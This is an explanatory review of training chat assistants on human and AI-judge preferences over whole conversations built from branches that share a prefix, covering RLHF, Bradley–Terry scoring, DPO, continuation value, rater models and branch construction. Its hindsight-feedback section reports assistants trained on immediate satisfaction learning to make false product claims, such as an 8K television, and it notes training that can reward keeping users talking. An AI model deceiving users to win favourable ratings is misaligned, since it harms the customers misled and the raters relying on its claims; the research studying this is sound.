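# Learning human preferences over whole conversations from branches that share a beginning

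## Conversations, branches and preferences: the background

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on comparisons. A person picks the better of two replies to the same message, and after training on many thousands of these choices, the assistant produces more replies of the kind people prefer. Learning from branching conversations extends this method to whole conversations. A developer continues a conversation from the same point in two or more ways, lets each continuation run to its end, and asks people or AI judges which conversation went better. Developers hope this will produce assistants whose conversations go well as a whole, since a conversation can go badly even if each reply looks good when it appears.

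Learning preferences over whole conversations builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the modern form of RLHF to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between stretches of play by software agents in Atari games. Raters began comparing single replies later, when researchers applied the method to language models. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, made RLHF famous. Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where software can check the result. AI judges have also taken over part of the raters' work. Lambert reports that AI preferences do about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Much of the research on branching relies on AI judges and on language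 models that play the user, which matters when interpreting its results.

### How comparisons train a dialogue model

The basic recipe has three steps. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on examples of requests and good answers, until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Raters then compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores how good a piece of conversation is. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the text so far. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to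 Lambert.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The choices were noisy, with Anthropic's own researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The data also don't show what the worker would have written back to the losing reply, because the conversation always continued from the winning one.

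Since raters disagree, the reward model has to predict how often they will prefer one item to another. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model for this. It gives each item *i* a score $r_i$ and assumes that the chance of preferring *i* to *j* is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

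Two items with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 means that the higher-scoring item wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The formula can also be used to estimate the lead from raters' choices. If 70 raters out of 100 choose *i*, the best-fitting lead is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a Bradley–Terry score of 5 means nothing by itself. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This loss is large when the model gives the rejected reply the higher score.

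A reward model is still only an imitation of the raters, and Bai and colleagues found that it became a less reliable guide as the policy climbed to higher scores. The usual precaution is KL regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before the last step:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

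Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply, KL a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call the constraint important because it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Bai and colleagues, however, set β to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

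*Direct Preference Optimization* introduces a method, DPO, that reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For the policy that solves the problem above, the reward of a reply equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt, so a developer can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss with these scaled log-ratios and train the policy directly on the raters' choices.

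### What goes wrong in a dialogue

All of these formulas take the prompt *x* as given. In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. Reinforcement learning normally deals with long sequences of actions and consequences, but here each episode has only one action. Developers apply this set-up to dialogue by treating the earlier turns as part of the prompt. They may split a four-turn conversation into four training examples, each with everything before it as context, or train only on the last reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the DPO experiments on Anthropic's conversations used only the last reply.

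This is harmless when a user asks for the capital of Peru, but it becomes a problem when a reply changes what the user says next.

Suppose a user asks for help with a trip but gives no dates or budget. Reply A is a full itinerary, and reply B asks for the dates and budget. A looks more helpful at first because it does what the user asked, while B gives the user more to do. A rater who must choose at this point will probably choose A. The reward model will then score itineraries higher than questions, and the last step of training will make the policy more likely to send an itinerary to the next user who gives no dates.

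Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that language models so often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one reading of it because annotators favour a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question, which leaves the request unanswered. They present this as speculation, though they have some evidence for it. On factual questions with several possible readings, they labelled opening replies by how the exchange ended, after the user had answered any clarifying question and the model had replied again. Models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5% higher than models trained on ordinary labels on F1, which here measures how well the model's answers match those the various users wanted. Language models played the users, working from answers that human annotators had supplied. The result is consistent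 with the suspected cause, but it does not show that commercial assistants acquired the habit this way.

A stronger claim is that no amount of care on the rater's part would fully solve the problem. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that the quality of a reply can change dramatically with what comes after it, so that a rater can hardly choose between answering and asking without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot then does with the reaction. Their other example is a car dealer who opens with too high a price. As a single message it looks like a mistake, but it may belong to a strategy that ends in a better sale. (Better for the dealer, that is. A score for whole conversations still has to be a score for the right thing.)

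Judging single replies need not give the wrong answer, because good raters already look ahead. An experienced travel agent would choose B without seeing the rest of the conversation. But the agent's choice is based on a forecast of how the conversation will go, and the training data record that forecast in the same form as a less experienced rater's first impression. The next section discusses how much raters can tell from a single reply.

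Adding up the rewards for each turn does not help either. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high reward at every turn need not lead to a high reward at the end. In its example, a user wants an engaging article. A model trained in the usual way might draft a good introduction when asked, and later a good list of conclusions, but the article could still be incoherent. If the model instead asked whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction, it would get a lower reward at that turn but a higher one overall.

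The fixed prompt has another problem, which would remain even if every rater had perfect foresight. The earlier turns in the training data came from another model, often an older one, but in use they come from the policy itself. Suppose every trip conversation in the old data opens with an itinerary, and the new policy has learned to open with a question. Its second reply now has to deal with a user who has just supplied dates and a budget, which the training data never covered. Gao and colleagues call this covariate shift, the statistical term for a mismatch between the inputs a model trains on and those it receives in use. Low training error is then weak evidence of how well the model will do in a live conversation. Their remedy is to train on conversations that the current policy produced, which researchers call on-policy data.

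Tests of dialogue models can have the same blind spot. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static tests, which fix the transcript in advance, from interactive ones, in which the next input depends on the model's reply. It classes most MT-Bench-style tests as static. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn dialogues, and the second user message in each is the same whatever the model said first. A model that asks for dates therefore gets no credit for what the user's answer would have let it do.

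### Prefixes, branches and continuation value

Comparing finished conversations avoids the rater's difficulty, and giving them the same beginning makes the comparison informative about a particular reply. The shared beginning, called the prefix, ends with a user message. In the trip example, it is the opening request. Each continuation is a branch, which starts with the assistant's next reply, and the turn at which the continuations first differ is the branch point. A completed branch is one that someone has continued, with user turns, to the end of the conversation. A reply-level comparison compares replies A and B before anyone sees what follows. A conversation-level comparison is between two finished conversations, which may or may not share a prefix.

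The shared prefix matters because conversations differ in many ways besides the reply being compared. If reply A came from a chat about a weekend away and reply B from one about a three-month tour of six countries, a gap in final scores might only reflect that one request was harder. With a shared prefix, both replies answer the same request after the same conversation history.

What the developer would like to know about a reply is its continuation value: the average final score of the conversation if the assistant sends that reply and a stated policy then carries on. The usual symbol is Q. For a prefix *s*, a reply *y* and a policy π,

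$$Q^{\pi}(s, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(\text{finished conversation}) \;\big|\; \text{prefix } s,\ \text{reply } y,\ \text{then } \pi \,\big].$$

The average is over everything that can still vary after the reply, including the policy's later replies and the user's messages between them. Wu and colleagues use the same quantity, which they call "multiturn-aware reward". Their final score is the sum of task success, a length penalty and an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

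Now for some numbers, invented but easy to check. After the itinerary, the final score is 8 with probability 0.3, when the guesses about dates and money happen to suit the user, and 3 with probability 0.7, when they do not. After the question, the final score is 8 with probability 0.8, when the user answers and gets a plan that fits, and 2 with probability 0.2, when the user loses patience. Then

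$$Q(A) = 0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 3 = 4.5, \qquad Q(B) = 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8.$$

B is better by 2.3 on average, although A looks more helpful at first and the worst outcome, 2, can only follow B.

These values depend on the policy that continues the conversation as well as on the replies. If that policy ignores the dates once it has them, B loses most of its advantage and may well end up behind A. The values also depend on the user, since some people tolerate questions better than others. Because training changes the policy, it also changes the values it was meant to improve.

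Nobody can observe Q directly, but a developer can complete one branch from each reply, with the same policy continuing both, and subtract one final score from the other. Gao and colleagues build their method on the fact that this difference is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. A single pair can still be far off. In the trip example, if the two branches run independently, B's conversation scores higher 56% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and A's scores higher the remaining 20%. A developer who completed just one pair would therefore conclude one time in five that the itinerary was the better reply.

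## Deciding what the rater judges

In the trip example, completing one pair of branches takes two whole conversations and still leaves the developer with a one-in-five chance of picking the wrong reply. Showing a rater the two replies and asking which is better takes far less work. But "better" can mean several things, and the data will reflect only the meaning the rater had in mind.

Comparing two replies as they stand takes the least work, since nobody has to continue the conversation. The choices show which reply is clearer, more accurate or more complete at that moment. In the trip example, raters will mostly favour the itinerary.

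For about the same price, the developer can show the rater the same two replies and ask which will lead to the better conversation. The rater can then favour the clarifying question, but the choice mixes their idea of a good conversation with their forecast of how this one will go.

Completed branches spare the rater the guessing but make more work for everyone else. For Anthropic's crowdworkers, carrying every losing reply to an end would have meant about four more endings per conversation, with someone to write the user's side of each. Raters also have more to read. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a method that trains on judgements of short stretches of behaviour, argue that short stretches are easier to compare. Many short comparisons also carry more information than a few long ones of the same total length, since each yields only a single either-or choice. (Their own tests found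 that a stretch can be too short as well as too long.)

The developer can also skip the branching and compare two finished conversations that share only the opening request. For the trip, this is the same as comparing completed branches, because the assistant's first replies differ. The methods differ when the developer wants to know about the assistant's fifth reply, since two separately run conversations will have different histories by then. Comparing whole conversations is better for finding out which of two models converses better. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) says that ratings of whole dialogues capture coherence better. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares ways of having people test chatbots and finds that turn-by-turn choices are good at detecting changes in a model's performance during a conversation.

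### Can a rater judge a question before the user answers it?

The value of a clarifying question depends on the reply it leads to, so Zhang and colleagues propose that annotators answer the question themselves, read the model's next reply, and then judge whether the exchange gave them what they wanted. Several annotators, who may mean different things by the same request, judge each candidate response, and the one that satisfies the most annotators wins. A direct answer wins ties, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. Zhang and colleagues used simulated annotators in their experiments.

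How much of this does a rater of the trip conversation really need? Let *p* be the chance that the user answers the question instead of losing patience. Then

$$Q(B) = 8p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 6p,$$

which beats the itinerary's 4.5 whenever *p* is above about 0.42. So the rater doesn't have to see this user's answer. It is enough to know that most people who want a trip planned will give their dates when asked. A rater who knows that will choose B every time, and so does better than one who sees a single completed pair, where B's conversation scores higher only 56% of the time.

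But the formula assumes that the assistant uses the dates well. Suppose its plan is no better than the itinerary it would have guessed, with a 0.3 chance of an 8 and a 0.7 chance of a 3. Then Q(B) = 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0, and the itinerary is the better reply. The argument for waiting is strongest here, because the question reads the same in both cases, and an experienced travel agent knows customers but doesn't know what this particular model does with a date.

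One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this. They built a system that could either answer or ask, and compared it with a separate model trained to decide when to ask. Their system was worse at spotting requests that human annotators had marked as ambiguous (54% against 59%), but its final answers were slightly better, with an F1 of 24.3 against 23.9 out of 100. They attribute this small gain to the system having learned not to ask when it could not use the reply.

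They also ranked candidate clarifying questions with an off-the-shelf reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. Training on those rankings changed F1 by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points on three base models, while training on rankings by outcome raised it by 5 to 7 points on all three. Because a reward model made the reply-level choices, this is only weak evidence about careful human raters.

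Forecasts have another drawback that grows with the dataset. Luck averages out over many completed pairs, but a mistake that most raters share does not. If most raters wrongly believe that users hate questions, for example, more forecasts only make the developer more confident of the wrong answer.

### Feedback in hindsight

The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence the rater's forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary feedback encourages this, because a rater who has just talked to an assistant bases the forecast partly on what the assistant said. Training on the rater's satisfaction then favours replies that make people too optimistic. For example, if a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer is satisfied until the television arrives.

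Their remedy is to simulate the consequences and show them to the evaluator before asking for feedback. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and then works out whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

In the main experiment, each customer could choose from three products. The assistant could see their prices and features, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the result as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet a stated requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. An AI judge supplied all the training feedback, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. When it judged right after the conversation, satisfaction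 rose during training, but the scores for customers' actual results fell below zero.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained models on 200 people, with half using each model. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The first ratings were nearly equal, averaging 3.74 for the model trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight feedback. The second ratings averaged 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. The average result was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback model and 0.43 for the hindsight model, and their regret rates, based on returned purchases, were 64% and 23%.

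These differences are large and come from real people, although the chatbot's replies were pre-generated and the training used no human feedback. The setting also suits the method unusually well, because the simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. It is much harder to simulate whether a traveller will enjoy five days in Lima.

Participants gave their first rating after the conversation had ended, so a rater comparing two completed branches could have believed the same false claim. Completing a branch helps when the conversation itself shows the result, as when a user supplies dates and gets a plan that fits them. But if the plan includes a hotel that closed last year, both the user and the rater may be satisfied because they don't notice the error.

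### How to read a choice

Once the choices are in, the developer has to turn them into scores, and this requires an assumption about how raters think. Let *h* be a stretch of conversation that starts at prefix $s_0$ and ends at $s_T$. At turn *t* the assistant sends reply $y_t$, the user responds, and the turn earns a reward $r_t$ by the rater's standards, which nobody else observes. $V^*(s)$ is the average reward still to come from *s* under the best possible policy, and $Q^*(s,y)$ is the continuation value of *y* when that policy carries on. Three candidates for the rater's score are

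$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{partial return:}\quad & G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \\
\text{regret:}\quad & R(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, y_t)\big] \\
\text{bootstrapped return:}\quad & B(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + \hat V(s_T)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each goes into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score, with a minus sign for regret, since less is better.

Raters are usually assumed to judge by partial return, which means they add up the rewards in each clip and ignore everything else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this goes wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so partial return favours the first. Knox and colleagues propose regret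 instead, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

Regret assumes that raters know what the best decision was. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often don't, and that these are exactly the cases where AI systems are supposed to help. Their bootstrapped return adds the rater's estimate of the value of what comes next, $\hat V$, which may be wrong. For example, a rater may wrongly believe that users hate questions. A developer who interprets this rater's choices as regret, and assumes the rater's beliefs are correct, may conclude that the rater dislikes questions for their own sake. With bootstrapped return, the developer can attribute the mistake to $\hat V$ without changing the inferred reward.

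Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. Some reward function must capture the person's goals, and the person must prefer one stretch to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following it. The proof also assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the starting point stops mattering in the long run of the imagined future. Any pair of *r* and $\hat V$ that accounts for all the person's choices between stretches of every length then contains a reward function with the right goals, however mistaken the imagined futures are. That is far more choices than any developer will collect from conversations.

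Assmus and colleagues ask their raters for a more modest forecast. The raters need only a rough idea of how the policy they are watching would continue, which is close to the continuation value a developer wants to know.

For completed branches much of this disagreement disappears. Suppose each reply leads to one certain next state. Then $Q^*(s_t,y_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, and when the terms of regret are added up, the values in the middle cancel:

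$$R(h) = V^*(s_0) - G(h) - V^*(s_T).$$

No reward follows a finished conversation, so $V^*(s_T)=0$. If both branches start from the same prefix, $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and cancels when we compare their regrets. This gives $R(h_2)-R(h_1) = G(h_1)-G(h_2)$, so partial return and regret predict the same choices. Bootstrapped return does too, provided the rater knows that the conversation is over.

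Completed branches from a shared prefix have the same start and a proper end, but user replies are random. With randomness, a finished conversation has

$$G(h) = V^*(s_0) - R(h) + L(h), \qquad L(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,y_t)\big].$$

*L* is luck, the amount by which each turn went better or worse than it would on average after that reply. For example, the itinerary might happen to suit its user and score 8, while the user who got the question loses patience and the conversation scores 2. A rater who goes by partial return would prefer the itinerary by 6 points. If the averages under the best possible policy are 4.5 for the itinerary and 6.8 for the question, a rater who goes by regret would still prefer the question by 2.3 points, because asking was the right decision. The two raters disagree because luck added 3.5 points to the itinerary branch and took 4.8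 from the question branch.

Both raters are useful if the developer knows which is which. If the developer mistakes the second rater's choice for a judgment of the outcome, the reward model will learn to give high scores to conversations in which the user gave up.

A subtler weakness of outcome judgements is that they may show only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are. Knox and colleagues demonstrate this with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, but a perfectly consistent rater who judges outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11. Real raters are inconsistent, which helps, because the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the distances between outcomes from how often they disagree. A rater who judges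 decisions would show directly whether the gamble was worth taking.

Differences in conversation length cause another problem for partial return. Adding the same constant to the reward for every turn doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, but it can change what the trained model does. If each extra turn adds reward, training can teach the model to keep the user talking. Comparing branches of different lengths helps to determine the constant.

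When raters compare single replies, the regret model makes standard chat training easier to justify. That training treats the learned score as an immediate reward and ignores later turns, a decision that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, call unexplained. They point out that if raters choose by regret, the score estimates the reply's advantage, $Q^*(s,y) - V^*(s)$, which already accounts for later turns. Picking the reply with the highest score is then the right policy even over a long conversation, and the code doesn't need to change. This argument depends on whether raters do think ahead, and do it well.

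### How people actually choose

In a 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues tested this with a driving game. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where each move cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the drive. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 choices remained.

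Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the probability each model gave to each choice. The average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57% (a geometric average). Regret fits better than partial return, though neither fits closely. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when learning from small samples of choices, while both models led to it with large samples.

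The van always went where the driver sent it, so luck played no part. Under those conditions, regret differs from a correct guess about what comes next only by the value of the starting point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but it can't show whether they forgive bad luck.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose. Some participants saw the partial return or the regret of each drive on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of the two, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named the quantity. Another experiment trained people with the van and tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards. The table gives the share of choices that matched those of someone who follows each model perfectly, first for the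 control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

In every control group, people's preferences matched regret more closely than partial return, as in the 2022 experiment. Training could shift preferences toward either one in the game people had learned, but only the effect of partial-return training carried over to the new game. People trained on regret agreed with it more (6.6 on a 7-point scale, against 4.8 for partial return), but they felt less able to calculate it and found it harder to concentrate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue and suggest teaching people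 to judge regret by intuition instead.

Training raters to follow a preference model more closely did not always produce a better reward function. In the original game, people trained on partial return made choices that matched that model far better than the control group's did, but the reward function learned from their choices performed worse. The researchers attributed this to the problem partial return has with constants.

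Showing the quantity on the screen requires knowing the true rewards, which no developer knows, and training takes time. Changing the question takes almost no effort. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people's choices were already close to regret. Of the 60 recruits, 33 had failed the attention and understanding checks, so these groups were small and selected.

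The final experiment is the closest to dialogue because it added luck. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, much as an assistant can ask a question without knowing what the user will say. Groups of ten saw either the neutral question, the one about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither of the special questions moved people significantly towards its intended model, and the last one moved them significantly towards regret instead. A developer who wants raters to judge a reply by its expected effect therefore can't rely on the wording of the question, and would do better to train the raters and check their choices on cases where the right answer is known.

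## Building branches from a shared prefix

Before anyone can compare two branches, the developer has to find a prefix, pick a turn to branch at, sample replies, get someone to answer them, and decide when to stop and which branch to continue. These choices determine which situations the trained model learns about and can change the cost of a dataset by orders of magnitude.

### Where the prefixes come from

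Opening messages are easy to get. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,000 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Writing openings was so popular that a lottery decided which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the dataset, 52,159 contain only an opening message, and only 10,968 are complete. Language models can write openings too. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model given about ten good human examples. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds of prompt.

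Prefixes for later turns are harder to get because somebody has to hold the first part of the conversation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web, on prefixes from several sources. Some were single questions from a public dataset or from a language model prompted to write hostile ones. Others were human conversations cut off at a random point. Cutting up old conversations takes little work, but they contain an older model's replies, which reintroduces the covariate shift that Gao and colleagues warn about. Sparrow was therefore also trained on conversations of up to 12 messages in which it had written both sides.

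In more recent work, the current policy often produces the whole prefix. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a coach that helps people change their habits. A simulated client is first given a persona with a job, health problems, goals and obstacles. The current coach and client then talk for three exchanges before branching starts. This keeps the prefixes on-policy, but there were few of them. Training used three trees in each of 13 rounds, which covered only 39 personas.

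In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a finished story, news article or drawing. A language model lists the requirements the piece satisfies and makes them gradually vaguer, so that "a tabby cat" becomes "a cat" and then "a pet". Another prompt turns some of the vaguest requirements into an opening request. The developer then knows what would eventually satisfy the simulated user, although the user doesn't know yet.

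### Choosing the turn

A reply early in the conversation has the most influence on how it ends. But its final score also depends on chance variation in every later message, and each branch has to run for almost the full length of the conversation. Late branches need fewer new messages and have less noisy scores, but the replies they compare have less influence on the outcome. In the trip example, the choice between asking for dates and guessing them comes at the first turn. A developer who branched only at the sixth turn might learn which hotel description travellers prefer, but not when to ask for details instead of guessing them.

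Long and colleagues say that branch points should cover a range of turns, so that both early and late decisions get compared. But in their experiments, every tree branched at the coach's fourth and sixth turns out of eight, so the coach's first three replies, which are supposed to build trust, were never compared with alternatives.

The trees were also weighted toward the sixth turn. At the fourth turn the coach wrote three replies and the client answered each in three ways, which produced nine conversations. Each of these branched again at the sixth turn, so a tree had one branch point at the fourth turn and nine at the sixth. Three replies form three pairs, so each branch point allowed at most three comparisons. A tree could therefore supply at most 30 comparisons, 27 of them about the sixth turn.

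Any tree that keeps branching has this imbalance. *Conversation Forests* (2025), which trains models for medical conversations, addresses it when calculating rewards. It compares each final reply only with replies to the same message and normalises scores separately at each depth, so the many final turns don't set the scale for the few early ones. There are still too few early decisions, which only more trees or a different choice of branch points would fix.

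Going back to a branch point is simple if the conversation is only text. If the assistant can also take actions, the developer has to undo their effects before starting another branch. For example, if the assistant books the last hotel room in one branch, the room must be free again when the next one starts. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) does this by saving the conversation, the random seed, and the state of the agent, its tools and the user simulator before each user message. It varies the user's messages rather than the assistant's because it is designed for testing, but the same snapshots would work for comparing replies.

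### How many replies, and whose

Anthropic's workers saw two replies at a time. Sparrow's raters often saw four, two that used search results and two that didn't, so their choices also taught the model when to search. Ranking all four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, while picking only the best gives three, because the rater doesn't rank the other three against each other.

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had written, and the organisers merged the rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Many users found that the project's models followed instructions better after reinforcement learning, but the models didn't improve as consistently as InstructGPT had. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because the reward model had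 learned to rank replies written by people but then had to score replies written by a language model.

A clear winner is easier to get when the replies come from two different models. Kim and colleagues paired replies from GPT-4o-mini, which had no special instructions, with replies from GPT-4.1, which they had told to explore ideas with the user. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 won 73% of the turns. But neither was the model they were training, and a model that learns from such pairs may pick up GPT-4.1's general style along with its habit of offering options.

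Sampling every reply from the policy avoids this, but the replies become more alike as training proceeds. Bai and colleagues kept some variety by putting several versions of their model in the interface at once. Long and colleagues had a related problem. An AI judge scored their coach on three skills, and one reply beat another only if it was at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Each round usually produced 50 to 70 of a possible 90 pairs.

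Long and colleagues also asked a trained practitioner, who had not seen the AI judge's choices, to judge 80 of the pairs with the largest score differences. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62. Agreement was 18 out of 20 for pairs from round 3, 13 out of 20 in round 9 and 15 out of 20 in round 12. They think agreement fell because the replies had become harder to tell apart, though with 20 pairs per round, part of the decline could be chance. The practitioner saw only the conversation up to the branch point and the two replies, while the scores behind the AI judge's choices also included what happened later. The agreement therefore supports the judge's assessment of the replies themselves more than its estimates of their consequences.

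### Who plays the user

Each new branch needs someone to write the user's next message. In Anthropic's interface, the crowdworker who had chosen the assistant's reply did this, and had only one branch to continue. OpenAssistant divided the work into single messages, so one volunteer could ask a question, two others could answer it, and two more could respond to those answers as the user. This let people continue several branches, but the person writing the user's next message often wasn't the one who had made the original request, so in the trip example the dates would come from someone who wasn't planning a trip.

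Glaese and colleagues had the model write several candidates for each user and assistant message, and a rater picked the best one. Raters therefore controlled where the conversation went without having to write it.

With a user simulator, a developer can sample several user answers to the same reply. Long and colleagues sample three, which helps to distinguish a good reply from one that got a good answer by chance. They also train the simulated client to prefer messages that are followed by worse coaching, so that the conversations get harder as the coach improves. After 12 rounds, the coach scored 4.25 out of 5 from the AI judge, while a coach trained with an unchanging client scored 3.10.

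However, this test paired both coaches with the trained client from round 8, which favours the coach that had practised with such clients. With that client, the co-trained coach scored 0.92 points higher than GPT-5.5, which had the judge's scoring rules in its prompt. With three other simulated clients, it led by 0.07 and 0.09 points with two and fell slightly behind with the third. The trained client had also become unusually emotional. When Long and colleagues tested each version of the client on the same untrained coach, the share of the client's turns that were mainly emotional rose from 13.5% before training to 82.5% in round 8. The judge's rules make it hard for a coach to score well on such turns, so training encouraged the client to produce them whether or not real clients talk that way.

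Unlike most simulated users, which have a complete list of wishes and reveal an item when the assistant asks about it, Kim and colleagues' users start with a few vague wishes, each of which may lead to more specific ones. The user discovers a specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or shows an example that satisfies it. Near misses also help. After enough of them, the user begins to realise what is missing, but until then can say only that something isn't quite right. The assistant's reward for a turn is the number of newly discovered wishes, minus a penalty of at most 1 for length.

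The trip example could have a different result with such a user. A traveller who doesn't know whether they want beaches or mountains can't answer a question about which they prefer, and three short sketches of possible trips might help them more.

In simulated creative writing conversations, this training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2% to 44.0% on a measure of how many wishes it helped users discover, while prompting alone raised it to 39.0%. The researchers then had 75 people each write something with one of the three versions. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. Each group had about 25 people, so the gap between the trained and original models is one person. The study gave stronger support to one of the simulator's assumptions, that users don't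 go back on wishes they have discovered, since people reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations.

### How far to continue

Anthropic and Kim et al. continued each conversation only from the winning reply, so their data compare individual replies, even though the conversations look like sequences of branches. OpenAssistant continued several replies to the same message, but its volunteers ranked only the replies, not the conversations that followed.

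Long and colleagues continue every branch to the coach's eighth turn, and they give sibling replies the same number of continuations so that their averages are based on equally many attempts. Eight turns is short for a coaching session. The role-played sessions they used for the coach's initial training had a median of 12 or 13 coach turns. Most branches therefore probably stop before the coach and client have finished making a plan, and a reply whose benefit would have appeared only in the plan gets no credit for it.

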